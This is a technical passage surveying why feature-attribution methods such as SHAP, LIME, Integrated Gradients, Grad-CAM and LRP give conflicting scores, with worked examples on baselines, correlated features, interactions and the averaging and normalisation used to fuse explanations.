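On loan data, random error explains very little of the disagreement between SHAP and LIME. The main alternative explanation is that attribution methods measure different quantities. One method compares the prediction with the output for a slightly altered input, another with the output for a blank image, and a third with the average output over the data. The scores can then differ even if every calculation is exact, and averaging them makes no more sense than averaging a car's speed with the distance it has covered.

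### Four correct calculations for one prediction

Suppose a model computes $f(a, b) = 2a + ab$ and the input is $a = 1$, $b = 3$, so the output is 5. The table shows the results of four standard calculations for this prediction. The last column shows each pair of scores rescaled to sum to one.

| Calculation | Question | Scores for $a$, $b$ | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change when the feature changes slightly? | 5, 1 | 0.83, 0.17 |
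| Occlusion to zero | How much does the output fall if this feature alone becomes zero? | 5, 3 | 0.625, 0.375 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | How do the features divide the rise in output from 0 to 5? | 3.5, 1.5 | 0.70, 0.30 |
| Shapley values, baseline (1, 1) | How do the features divide the rise in output from 3 to 5? | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

The gradient is $(2 + b, a)$, which is $(5, 1)$ here. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 0, and setting $b$ to zero lowers it to 2. For the Shapley values with baseline $(0, 0)$, changing $a$ from its baseline to its actual value adds 2 if done before changing $b$ and 5 if done after. Changing $b$ adds 0 if done first and 3 if done second. With baseline $(1, 1)$, $a$ already has its baseline value, so the whole rise in output is due to $b$.

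Three of the four calculations give $a$ a much larger share than the other feature, and the fourth gives it a share of zero. The average of the four pairs of shares is about $(0.54, 0.46)$, which suggests that the two features matter about equally, a result that none of the calculations supports. The average is not a rate of change, a loss of output or a share of either rise, so it answers none of the four questions. It also depends on which calculations are included. Without the fourth, it would be $(0.72, 0.28)$.

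For this input, the average answers a fifth question, because it gives the same shares as Shapley values with a baseline of about 0.42 for both features. But nobody chose that baseline, and at the input $(2, 1)$, no baseline with equal values for the two features reproduces the average of the same four calculations.

### Eight methods as linear fits

The result by Han and colleagues extends this argument from a toy formula to the eight methods that fit a linear model over some neighbourhood. Their framework, called local function approximation, defines the fitted model $g^*$, whose weights are the attribution for the input $x_0$:

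$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of linear models, and $\xi$ is a random alteration of the input, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ that defines the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from $f$ on an altered input. Squared error compares the outputs of the two models, while gradient matching compares their slopes. In the table, $\odot$ means multiplication feature by feature, so a zero in $\xi$ sets the corresponding feature to zero.

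| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $x_0 + \xi$, Gaussian noise with $\sigma \to 0$ | gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | $x_0 + \xi$, Gaussian noise | gradient matching |
| C-LIME | $x_0 + \xi$, Gaussian noise | squared error |
| Gradient times input | $\xi x_0$, $\xi$ uniform between $a$ and 1, with $a \to 1$ | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | $\xi x_0$, $\xi$ uniform between 0 and 1 | gradient matching |
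| LIME | $x_0 \odot \xi$, ones and zeros, LIME's exponential weights | squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | $x_0 \odot \xi$, ones and zeros, Shapley weights | squared error |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time set to zero | squared error, fitted to the drop in output |

C-LIME is a variant of LIME that adds noise to the features instead of switching them off.

Two of the rows are easy to derive. With Gaussian noise, gradient matching finds the weights $w$ that minimise the average of $\|\nabla f(x_0 + \xi) - w\|^2$. The mean of a set of vectors minimises the average squared distance to them, so $w$ is the average gradient over the noisy copies, which is SmoothGrad. For Integrated Gradients, the altered inputs lie on the line from a zero baseline to $x_0$. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to $\xi$ has an extra factor of $x_0$, so the fitted weights are the input times the average gradient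 along the line.

A different loss does not always change the result. SmoothGrad and C-LIME add the same noise but use different losses, and with enough samples they converge to the same scores. The kind of alteration has a larger effect. In a linear model, the three methods that add noise return the slopes $w_i$ and the other five return the products $w_i x_i$, the same division found among the gradient methods.

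Han and colleagues found the same division on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. Across 100 predictions, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave scores similar to each other, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input formed a second group with similar scores. The five methods in the second group alter the input in the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that their scores are right.

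The neighbourhood also determines what a method can detect. Han and colleagues show this with sine functions. If $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ and $x = 1$, the output is zero whether the feature is kept or set to zero. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion therefore give the feature a score of zero, although the gradient is $-\pi$ and a small change in $x$ would change the output.

### The no free lunch theorem

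Han and colleagues then prove that no single linear explanation can be accurate in every neighbourhood. Let

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, 0, x)$$

be the smallest worst-case loss that any model in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all possible inputs. The theorem says that if an explanation $g^*$ has a loss of at most $\epsilon$ throughout one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its loss reaches at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

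The proof uses the input where $g^*$ fits worst. The loss there is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, because no linear model has a smaller worst-case loss. The second neighbourhood is the set of points on the straight line from $x_0$ to that input.

For $f(x) = x^2$ between −1 and 1, the straight line with the smallest maximum error is the flat line at 1/2, which is never off by more than 1/2. At $x = 0.5$, the gradient gives the tangent $x - 0.25$. Within 0.1 of that point the tangent is off by at most 0.01, but at $x = -1$ it gives −1.25 where the true output is 1. The tangent is therefore useful for studying small changes around 0.5 but misleading for a comparison with −1.

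The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood can include inputs that no user cares about, and the theorem does not determine how much two particular methods will differ on a particular model. If $f$ is linear, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. Its main consequence is that "the best explanation" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the neighbourhood. Other impossibility results give stronger conclusions about whether one correct explanation exists.

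In an experiment on the life expectancy network, Han and colleagues found that each family of methods did best when the test used that family's own kind of alteration. They altered the features that each method had ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed. A good ranking should lead to a small change. When they set the features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

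### Why Grad-CAM and LRP need a separate account

This framework does not cover Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT or LRP. A linear fit uses only the outputs and gradients of $f$, but DeepLIFT and LRP scores can also depend on the network's internal structure.

Guided backpropagation has a more basic problem. Earlier theoretical work shows that it partly reconstructs the input image whatever the network's decision is. Both Han and colleagues and Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, cite this work. Sarpong and Commey add the experimental finding that randomizing the network's weights leaves the method's maps looking much the same. Saying that guided backpropagation answers a different question is therefore a poor defence of it, because its maps depend little on the model.

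Grad-CAM examines a different layer from the pixel methods, and its features are that layer's coarse cells. It also averages the gradients over each feature map, which can hide differences between cells. Suppose a feature map has two cells with activations 2 and 1, and the gradients of the class score are 3 and −1. The average gradient is 1, so this feature map adds 2 and 1 to the Grad-CAM heat map. HiResCAM, a variant, multiplies each cell's activation by its own gradient and gets 6 and −1. Increasing the second cell's activation lowers the class score, but Grad-CAM counts that cell as support for the class.

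Other variants change the question further. LayerCAM can combine maps from several layers, including earlier ones with finer grids. Eigen-CAM uses the main patterns of variation in the feature maps and ignores the class, so its map for "cat" is the same as its map for "dog". A fused explanation that includes Eigen-CAM therefore contains a map that does not depend on the class the user asked about.

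LRP can score individual pixels, but the meaning of these scores depends on the propagation rule. A pixel that counts strongly against the class can have a large negative score under the epsilon rule and a score of zero or above under the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Averaging an LRP map with a Grad-CAM map combines signed or unsigned pixel scores with unsigned scores for blocks of 16 by 16 pixels.

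DeepLIFT is closer to the methods in the framework. Sarpong and Commey report that its standard rule approaches Integrated Gradients when the input is close to the baseline and the network has only linear layers and simple monotone activations. This relation does not hold in networks with attention layers or skip connections. This may partly explain why Neely and colleagues found strong agreement between the two methods on an LSTM and almost none on a transformer, although an LSTM does not meet all the conditions either.

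### Five choices that define an attribution

Sarpong and Commey cover all these methods with a broader scheme. They describe an attribution method as a set of choices about five mathematical objects:

| Choice | What it settles | Methods it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | what it means for a feature to be absent | SHAP and its variants |
| Reference | what the input is compared with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP |
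| Path | the route from the reference to the input | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered inputs count as nearby | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | how each layer passes scores to the layer below | LRP, DeepLIFT |

The attributions depend on the path, even when the end points stay the same. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ and move from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. Along the straight line, each feature gets 1/2. If $x_1$ moves first, the output stays at zero until $x_2$ starts to move, so $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. Both attributions are complete because each sums to the total change in output, which depends only on the end points.

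*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies models that detect floods in satellite radar images, points out that an important region can get a low score if its values match the constant baseline used as the reference. Calm water usually looks dark on radar, so a black baseline could hide the flooded areas. Patch size also matters, because larger occluded patches test larger groups of pixels and can move the bright spots on the heat map. The paper also describes a climate study in which different baselines for Integrated Gradients and SHAP revealed complementary aspects of what the model had learned, and so helped answer different scientific questions.

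Sarpong and Commey hold the strictest form of this view. They derive from their scheme that a disagreement between two attributions is evidence about the model only to the extent that the attributions share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Otherwise, they write, the disagreement "reflects the choices, not the model".

### Tests against known effects

If baselines cause much of the disagreement, then methods should agree better once the comparison allows for different baselines. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested this on artificial data, where they knew how much each feature contributed. They sort the methods for neural networks into four groups:

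- **Prediction-sensitive methods**, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, measure how strongly the output reacts to small changes.
- **Fixed-reference methods**, such as gradient times input and LRP, compare the input with a reference that is built into the method, usually zero.
- **Reference-based methods**, such as Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, compare the input with one baseline that the user chooses.
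- **Shapley-based methods**, such as Deep-SHAP and Grad-SHAP, average the results of DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients over many baselines from the data.

Their introductory example is a regression problem with four independent features:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon.$$

$X_1$ and $X_2$ are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 2. $X_3$ is uniform between −1 and 2, $X_4$ is 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Koenen and Wright trained a ReLU network on 2,000 examples and explained its predictions for 1,000 others.

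The plain gradient gave $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ scores close to 1 regardless of the feature values. Gradient times input gave $X_2$ a score of about 2 on average. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave similar results to gradient times input. With the average feature values as the baseline, its scores for $X_2$ shifted down to centre on zero. The Shapley-based scores centred on zero for every feature.

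One invented example makes the consequences for rankings visible. Suppose a model has learned the formula exactly and the input is $(1, 2, 1.5, 1)$, which gives an output of 6.25. The scores would be:

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 1 | 6.25 |
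| Integrated Gradients, average values as baseline | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Shapley values, average output as baseline output | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 2.85 |

$X_2$ is the second most important feature with a zero baseline and the least important with an average baseline. Both results are right. Compared with zero, the value 2 adds 2 to the output, but 2 is also the average value of $X_2$, so it does not explain why this prediction differs from the average.

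Across many examples, however, the two scores for $X_2$ have a correlation of 1, because they equal $x_2$ with a zero baseline and $x_2 - 2$ with an average baseline. Koenen and Wright call such attributions proportional, allowing for a constant shift. The shift doesn't change the correlation for one feature, but it moves that feature up or down the ranking within each explanation. The measures used by Krishna and colleagues compare features within one explanation, so the shift counts as disagreement.

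Koenen and Wright repeated part of that earlier comparison on the COMPAS data and found that the methods gave different feature rankings for individual defendants. But each feature's scores across defendants correlated strongly between all the methods except plain gradients.

#### Preparing the data

In the main simulations, the outcome was a sum of separate feature effects plus noise, $\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j\, g(X_j) + \varepsilon$. The function $g$ was linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous, and other runs used categorical features. Koenen and Wright measured the correlation between each feature's true effects and its scores over 1,000 test examples. They repeated each setting 200 times with newly trained networks.

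The first simulation used 12 equally strong features and varied how the data were prepared. The plain gradient methods failed to track the true effects under any preparation. LRP with unequal weights for positive and negative relevance also did poorly, and was close to guessing on non-linear effects. Methods with a built-in zero reference got worse when the features were not centred on zero, especially for complicated effects. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT avoided this if they used the average feature values as the baseline, and then performed almost as well as the Shapley-based methods. When the features were rescaled to a mean of zero and the categories had standard encodings, most methods agreed, apart from the plain gradients and that version of LRP.

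#### Weak and strong effects

The second simulation mixed weak, medium and strong effects, with coefficients of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The reference-based and Shapley-based methods followed the true effects in all settings, and the Shapley-based methods were usually better on weak and medium effects. Gradient times input did well on linear and partly linear effects but only moderately well on other shapes. For features that are either 0 or 1, the plain gradient often had a strong negative correlation with the true effects, probably because it measures the slope at a single point and the network was trained only on the values 0 and 1 for these features.

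#### Separating relevant from irrelevant features

The third simulation tested whether the methods could identify which features matter at all. Only ten of the 20 features affected the outcome, and Koenen and Wright checked whether those ten had the largest absolute scores in each explanation. The plain gradient, which had failed in the first two simulations, separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly for linear and categorical effects, and did very well on non-linear effects when training data were scarce. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a single baseline did noticeably worse, although they had matched the Shapley-based methods before. Only the Shapley-based methods did well in all three simulations.

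The reversal occurs because a relevant feature in a linear model has the same slope everywhere, but its contribution is close to zero whenever its value is close to the baseline. The slope shows that the feature matters in general, while the contribution shows how much it affected a particular prediction.

The same distinction explains why the two research groups give opposite advice. Han and colleagues propose that a good method should recover the weights $w_i$ if the model is linear, so they recommend SmoothGrad, C-LIME and the plain gradient for continuous features. Koenen and Wright hold that the ideal score in a linear model is proportional to the contribution $w_i x_i$, and they call plain gradients unsuitable for explaining individual effects. Because the groups start from different questions, neither group's experiments could show that the other is wrong.

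#### How far the simulations reach

Koenen and Wright conclude that the disagreement is "mainly caused by different baselines". Their data support this for the models they built, but those models leave out two important sources of disagreement: dependence between features, and effects that depend on the value of another feature. Without these, every method that correctly computes a feature's contribution gets $\beta_j\, g(x_j)$ minus a constant that depends on the baseline, so the contributions are proportional almost by construction. Koenen and Wright acknowledge both omissions and note that they used only dense networks on tabular data.

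The "true effects" also describe the formula that generated the data, whereas an attribution explains the trained network. In the first simulation, the networks accounted for 91 to 92 per cent of the variance in new data for linear effects, but only 57 to 60 per cent for discontinuous effects. Some of the correlations may be low because the networks had learned the wrong function.

### Correlated features

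Once features are correlated, the two versions of the value function $v$ that Lundberg and Lee use come apart, and even exact Shapley calculations can disagree:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

Marginal SHAP, also called interventional SHAP, draws values for the absent features $X_{\bar S}$ from the data without regard to the known features. Conditional SHAP draws them from cases that match the known features' values.

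*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates the difference with the model $f(X_1, X_2) = X_1$, which ignores $X_2$. Suppose both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. Marginal SHAP gives $(1, 0)$. In conditional SHAP, knowing only that $X_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, so $X_2$ contributes 0.8 if it is added first and nothing if it is added after $X_1$. Averaging over the two orders gives $(0.6, 0.4)$.

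Each result is useful for a different purpose. Suppose an insurance model receives a customer's postcode and ethnicity but calculates the premium from the postcode alone. Marginal SHAP gives ethnicity a score of zero, which is correct for someone who wants to know what the formula uses. If ethnicity and postcode are correlated, conditional SHAP gives ethnicity a non-zero score, which helps someone who wants to know whether premiums differ by ethnicity. Averaging the two scores would give a result that is too high for the first purpose and too low for the second.

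*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) uses two applications to real data to argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional versions depends on whether the attribution should reflect the model or the relationships in the data. According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers still disagree about which to use. Some recommend the marginal version for almost every use, arguing that the conditional version confuses association with cause. Others prefer the conditional version for managing financial risk, because the marginal version runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The conditional version is difficult to use in practice, however, because it requires estimating how the features depend on each other for every subset.

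Software defaults can hide the choice between the conditional and marginal versions. TreeSHAP, a fast exact algorithm for models built from decision trees, offers one option that follows the paths through the trees and another that uses the marginal version. Two analysts can therefore report different "SHAP values" for the same prediction only because their settings differ. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases use the marginal version by default. The paper considers the conditional version more relevant for finding which features carry information about the prediction, and in that case it treats the model's behaviour on unrealistic combinations of feature values as a real drawback.

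### Interactions

Koenen and Wright's simulations also omit interactions, where features work together. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of treating an interaction. A pure effect measures a feature on its own and ignores the interaction. A full effect measures the feature with all the others present and counts the whole interaction, as occlusion does. A partial effect, such as a Shapley value, counts a share of the interaction.

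In the model $f = 2a + ab$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the interaction is the term $ab$, which equals 3 at the input $(1, 3)$. The pure effects are $(2, 0)$, the Shapley values are $(3.5, 1.5)$ and the full effects are $(5, 3)$. Each step, from pure effects to Shapley values and from Shapley values to full effects, adds half of the interaction, 1.5, to each feature's score. Herbinger and colleagues prove that, in general, if two attributions fill in absent features in the same way, their scores for a feature differ only by a weighted sum of the interactions that include it.

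Herbinger and colleagues give an example that combines both problems. The model is $f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$, where $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $X_4$ tends to be close to $X_3$. With marginal filling, the pure effect of $X_1$ is zero because its influence cancels out over the two values of $X_2$, but its full effect is $3x_1x_2$. $X_4$ has no interactions, but its pure effect is $2x_4$ with marginal filling and $2x_4 + \mathbb{E}[X_3 \mid X_4 = x_4]$ with conditional filling. At $x_4 = 1$ these are 2 and about 2.76. The extra 0.76 comes from $X_3$, which $X_4$ partly predicts. They then split the data into regions where such differences shrink.

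This result counts against the strict principle of Sarpong and Commey. The disagreement between occlusion and Shapley values with the same baseline measures how strongly the model's features interact, although by that principle it should reveal little about the model because the two methods use different sets of altered inputs. For $f = 2a + ab$, the two methods would give the same scores at every input only if the term $ab$ were absent. Disagreement between methods that make different choices can therefore be informative, if we know exactly how the choices differ.

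Deng and colleagues apply similar reasoning to fourteen methods, including Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT, which Han and colleagues' framework leaves out. They expand the model's output around a baseline as a Taylor series, a sum of terms that each involve one or more features. Terms with a single feature are independent effects, and terms with several are interaction effects. They prove that all fourteen methods compute a weighted sum of these effects and differ mainly in the weights.

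They illustrate this with a model that recognises study rooms:

$$f = 3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}},$$

where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. With all three objects present, Shapley values give each object a third of the interaction, so the book gets 3.67 and the desk and the lamp get 0.67 each. Occlusion gives each object the whole interaction, so the scores are 5, 2 and 2. They sum to 9, although the output is only 5.

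Deng and colleagues consider some weights better than others. They propose that a feature's independent effect should go entirely to that feature, and that an interaction should be divided in full among the features involved and no others. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with its standard rule meet these conditions, while occlusion fails because it counts interactions several times. Methods that meet the conditions can still disagree. For $f = ab^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, Shapley values give $(1/2, 1/2)$ and Integrated Gradients gives $(1/3, 2/3)$, because $b$ appears twice in the product. The mathematics also assumes a smooth model, so it applies to ReLU networks only through a smooth approximation.

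A single SHAP score can also mix the effects of correlation and interaction, even before anyone combines it with another method. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes synergy, where features achieve more together than apart, from redundancy, where they carry overlapping information. For the model $f = X_1$ with a correlation of 0.8, conditional SHAP starts from an effect of 1 for $X_1$ alone and 0.8 for $X_2$ alone. The total effect is only 1, so the redundancy is −0.8, which SHAP divides equally between the two features. An additive model of two independent features could produce the same final scores of 0.6 and 0.4.

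### When an average keeps its meaning

This view does not explain why two approximations of the same Shapley values correlate poorly, as Neely and colleagues found for Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. It also does not rule out every average. Shapley values depend linearly on the value function, so averaging them over several baselines gives the exact Shapley values for a baseline chosen at random from the same set. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP use this kind of averaging.

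For $f = 2a + ab$ at $(1, 3)$, the scores with baselines $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ are $(3.5, 1.5)$ and $(0, 2)$. Their average, $(1.75, 1.75)$, divides the difference between the output of 5 and the average baseline output of 1.5 between the two features. If each pair is first rescaled to sum to one, as is common before fusing different methods, the average becomes $(0.35, 0.65)$. The features no longer have equal scores, and the scores no longer divide any difference in the model's output.

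## The view that disagreement is error: averaging and voting

Averaging Shapley values over several baselines works because the values all measure the same kind of quantity. Supporters of fusion extend this reasoning to different methods. They assume that a prediction has one correct explanation, which Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and LRP all estimate with some error. Combining the methods should then cancel part of the error, just as the average of several rough measurements of a table is usually closer to its true length than a single measurement.

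There are practical reasons for this view too. Each method has different known defects. Plain gradients are speckled, Grad-CAM is coarse, and LIME's explanations change from run to run. The best method also varies from one network to the next, so a user who has to choose in advance may choose badly. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, stated this argument mathematically and tested it on image classifiers.

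### What averaging guarantees

Let $\phi^*$ be the assumed correct attribution, $\phi^{(1)}, \dots, \phi^{(M)}$ the attributions of the $M$ member methods, and $\bar\phi$ their average. The error of each member has two parts:

$$\phi^{(m)} - \phi^* = (\bar\phi - \phi^*) + (\phi^{(m)} - \bar\phi).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members produces a cross term that contains the average of $\phi^{(m)} - \bar\phi$. Deviations from an average always sum to zero, so the cross term vanishes, leaving

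$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \|\phi^{(m)} - \phi^*\|^2 = \|\bar\phi - \phi^*\|^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \|\phi^{(m)} - \bar\phi\|^2.$$

The mean error of the members equals the error of their average plus the spread of the members around that average. Since the spread cannot be negative, the average is at least as accurate as a typical member, and more accurate whenever the members disagree.

Suppose the correct score for a feature is 0.6 and two methods give 0.6 and 1.0. Their squared errors are 0 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.08. The average score, 0.8, has a squared error of 0.04, which is lower than that mean by 0.04, the variance of the two scores around their average. Averaging therefore gives a smaller expected squared error than choosing one of the two methods at random, but the first method alone has no error.

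The average of two methods' scores is more accurate than the better score only if one score is too high, the other is too low, and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. For example, if the true value is 0.6 and the methods give 0.5 and 0.8, the average is 0.65. Its squared error is 0.0025, compared with 0.01 for the better method. If both scores were too high, the average would lie between them and could not be more accurate than the lower one.

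Averaging helps more when there are many independent estimates. If each estimate's error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $M$ estimates has variance $\sigma^2/M$. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no unbiased combination of attributions from $M$ independently trained models has lower variance. Different methods applied to one model aren't independent, and averaging doesn't remove any error they share.

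The decomposition also holds for any value of $\phi^*$. If the correct score in the first example were 2, the members' mean error would be 1.48 and the error of the average 1.44, again a difference of 0.04. The algebra therefore shows what averaging would achieve if a correct explanation existed, but not that one exists. A user can calculate the spread from the attributions alone, but cannot tell from a large spread how far the average is from the truth.

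### Building a fused explanation

Fusing heat maps takes four steps: matching their resolutions, deciding how to treat positive and negative scores, normalising the scores and combining them. Each step can change which feature ranks highest.

#### Resolution

Averaging works cell by cell, so all the maps need the same grid. One can enlarge the coarse maps by interpolation, as in Guided Grad-CAM, or average the fine scores within larger patches. *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, ESANN conference, April 2026) averages the absolute values of the pixel scores in each patch. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the signed scores first and then takes the absolute value, so patches with mixed signs score low.

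The two procedures can rank the same patches in opposite orders. A patch with pixel scores of 3, −3, 1 and −1 gets 2 from the first procedure and 0 from the second, while a patch with four scores of 1 gets 1 from both. Neither procedure measures what would happen if the whole patch were missing.

Colour images add another choice, how to pool scores across channels, because many methods return three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways of pooling these scores on images of barley grains. The mean and the maximum can be negative, while the largest absolute value and the root mean square discard the sign.

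The pixel-flipping test replaces the pixels with the highest attribution first and measures how far the predicted probability falls. Higher test scores are better. For grains with pink fusarium, a fungal infection, the plain gradient scored 0.70 when the colour channels were pooled by their mean and 0.30 when they were pooled by their largest absolute value. Guided backpropagation scored 0.10 with the mean and 0.43 with the largest absolute value. The same method can therefore look like a strong or a weak member of the ensemble depending on how the colours are pooled.

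#### Signs

If three methods give a feature the scores $v$, $v$ and $-2v$, the average is zero, although all three methods mark the feature as relevant. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues use this example to argue against plain averaging in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024). They rank features by absolute score, take a weighted average of the ranks, and multiply it by 1 plus 0.15 for each method that disagrees about the sign. A low rank number means an important feature, so the penalty moves disputed features down the list without removing them.

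*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) averages explanations of different models and counts it as an advantage that positive and negative scores cancel, because this penalises strong conflicts over sign. Zero is a reasonable estimate if the conflict is due to random error. But if one method compares the input with a baseline of zero and another with the data average, both signs may be correct, and cancelling them loses information.

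#### Normalisation

Scores in different units need a common scale. Rieger and Hansen divide each map by its sum, so that its scores add up to one. This fails when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. For example, scores of 1 and −0.99 would become 100 and −99. In their main experiments, they avoid the problem by keeping only the positive scores.

Other papers scale the scores differently. *Beyond single-model XAI* divides each list of scores by the square root of the sum of the squared scores. *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal* (2025) rescales Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT maps to run from 0 to 1. In *NormEnsembleXAI*, Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024) test standardisation, which subtracts the mean from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation.

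This choice can greatly affect the combined result, as a small example shows. Suppose method 1 scores three superpixels A, B and C at 6, 3 and 1, and method 2 scores them at 0.30, 0.38 and 0.32. The table shows the average of the two methods' scores after each kind of normalisation.

| Normalisation | A | B | C | Top superpixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.15 | 1.69 | 0.66 | A |
| Divide by the sum | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.21 | A |
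| Divide by the vector length | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.35 | A |
| Divide by the largest score | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.50 | A |
| Stretch to run from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.13 | B |
| Standardise | 0.16 | 0.61 | −0.76 | B |
| Replace scores by ranks (1 is best) | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | B |

Method 1 gives superpixel A a large lead, while method 2 scores all three superpixels almost equally, with B slightly ahead. Dividing by a constant keeps method 2's scores nearly equal, so method 1 determines the result. Stretching, standardising and ranking all magnify B's small lead in method 2. The better choice depends on whether method 2's scores are close because the superpixels matter about equally or only because method 2 produces low contrast.

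Standardising also gives C a negative score, although both methods scored it above zero. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues warn that subtracting a mean or median can turn evidence for a class into apparent evidence against it.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) compares three ways of scaling by division and one ranking rule for averaging repeated fits of a model. All four give the same top features for each individual fit, so their results can differ only when the fits are combined. A user who inspects the fits one by one will not notice the effect of the scaling.

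The effect matters most when the final explanation is short. In their loan audit, Pratama and Tseng average the normalised SHAP and LIME scores and keep the top four features. Which four they keep depends on how the features are ranked, and SHAP and LIME ranked them differently.

#### Combining

The simplest combination is the average. Rieger and Hansen call the average of their sum-to-one maps AGG-Mean. Their second version, AGG-Var, reduces the scores of pixels on which the methods disagree:

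$$\phi_i^{\text{AGG-Var}} = \frac{\bar\phi_i}{\sigma_i + \epsilon},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the members' scores for pixel $i$. The constant $\epsilon$ prevents pixels with almost no spread from getting enormous scores. Rieger and Hansen set it to ten times the average $\sigma$ in the dataset, after trying factors of 1, 10 and 100. With such a large constant, the formula divides a pixel with average spread by 11 units and a pixel with no spread by 10. Complete agreement therefore raises a score by only 10 per cent, and AGG-Var stays close to AGG-Mean.

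Taking the maximum keeps every pixel that at least one method marks, while the minimum keeps only those that all of them mark. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, mix the maximum and the average. They fuse a Grad-CAM map with one from Score-CAM, which covers parts of the image and weights the feature maps by the resulting class scores. After removing weak gradient scores and weighting the maps, they combine the two scores $L_1$ and $L_2$ of each pixel:

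$$L = S \max(L_1, L_2) + (1 - S)\,\frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}, \qquad S = 1 - |L_1 - L_2|.$$

Dekdegue and colleagues describe this as reinforcing pixels where the maps agree and blending those where they conflict. But if $D$ is the difference between the two scores, the formula simplifies to their average plus $D(1-D)/2$. The added term is zero when the maps agree exactly and peaks at 0.125 when they differ by 0.5. Dekdegue and colleagues also report that Fusion-CAM outperforms other CAM variants and that every stage contributes. If so, this stage must help for some reason other than rewarding exact agreement.

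### AGG-Mean and AGG-Var on ImageNet

Rieger and Hansen tested their two averages on five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each average combined the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. They also ran LIME for comparison but left it out of the fused maps.

The test divided each photograph into about 300 segments and replaced them with an uninformative value, starting with those with the highest heat-map scores. If the heat map is accurate, the class score should fall early. The result is the area above the curve of the class score, so higher is better.

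| Network | Best single method | AGG-Mean | AGG-Var |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Grad-CAM, 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | Grad-CAM, 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | guided backpropagation, 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM, 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | SmoothGrad, 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |

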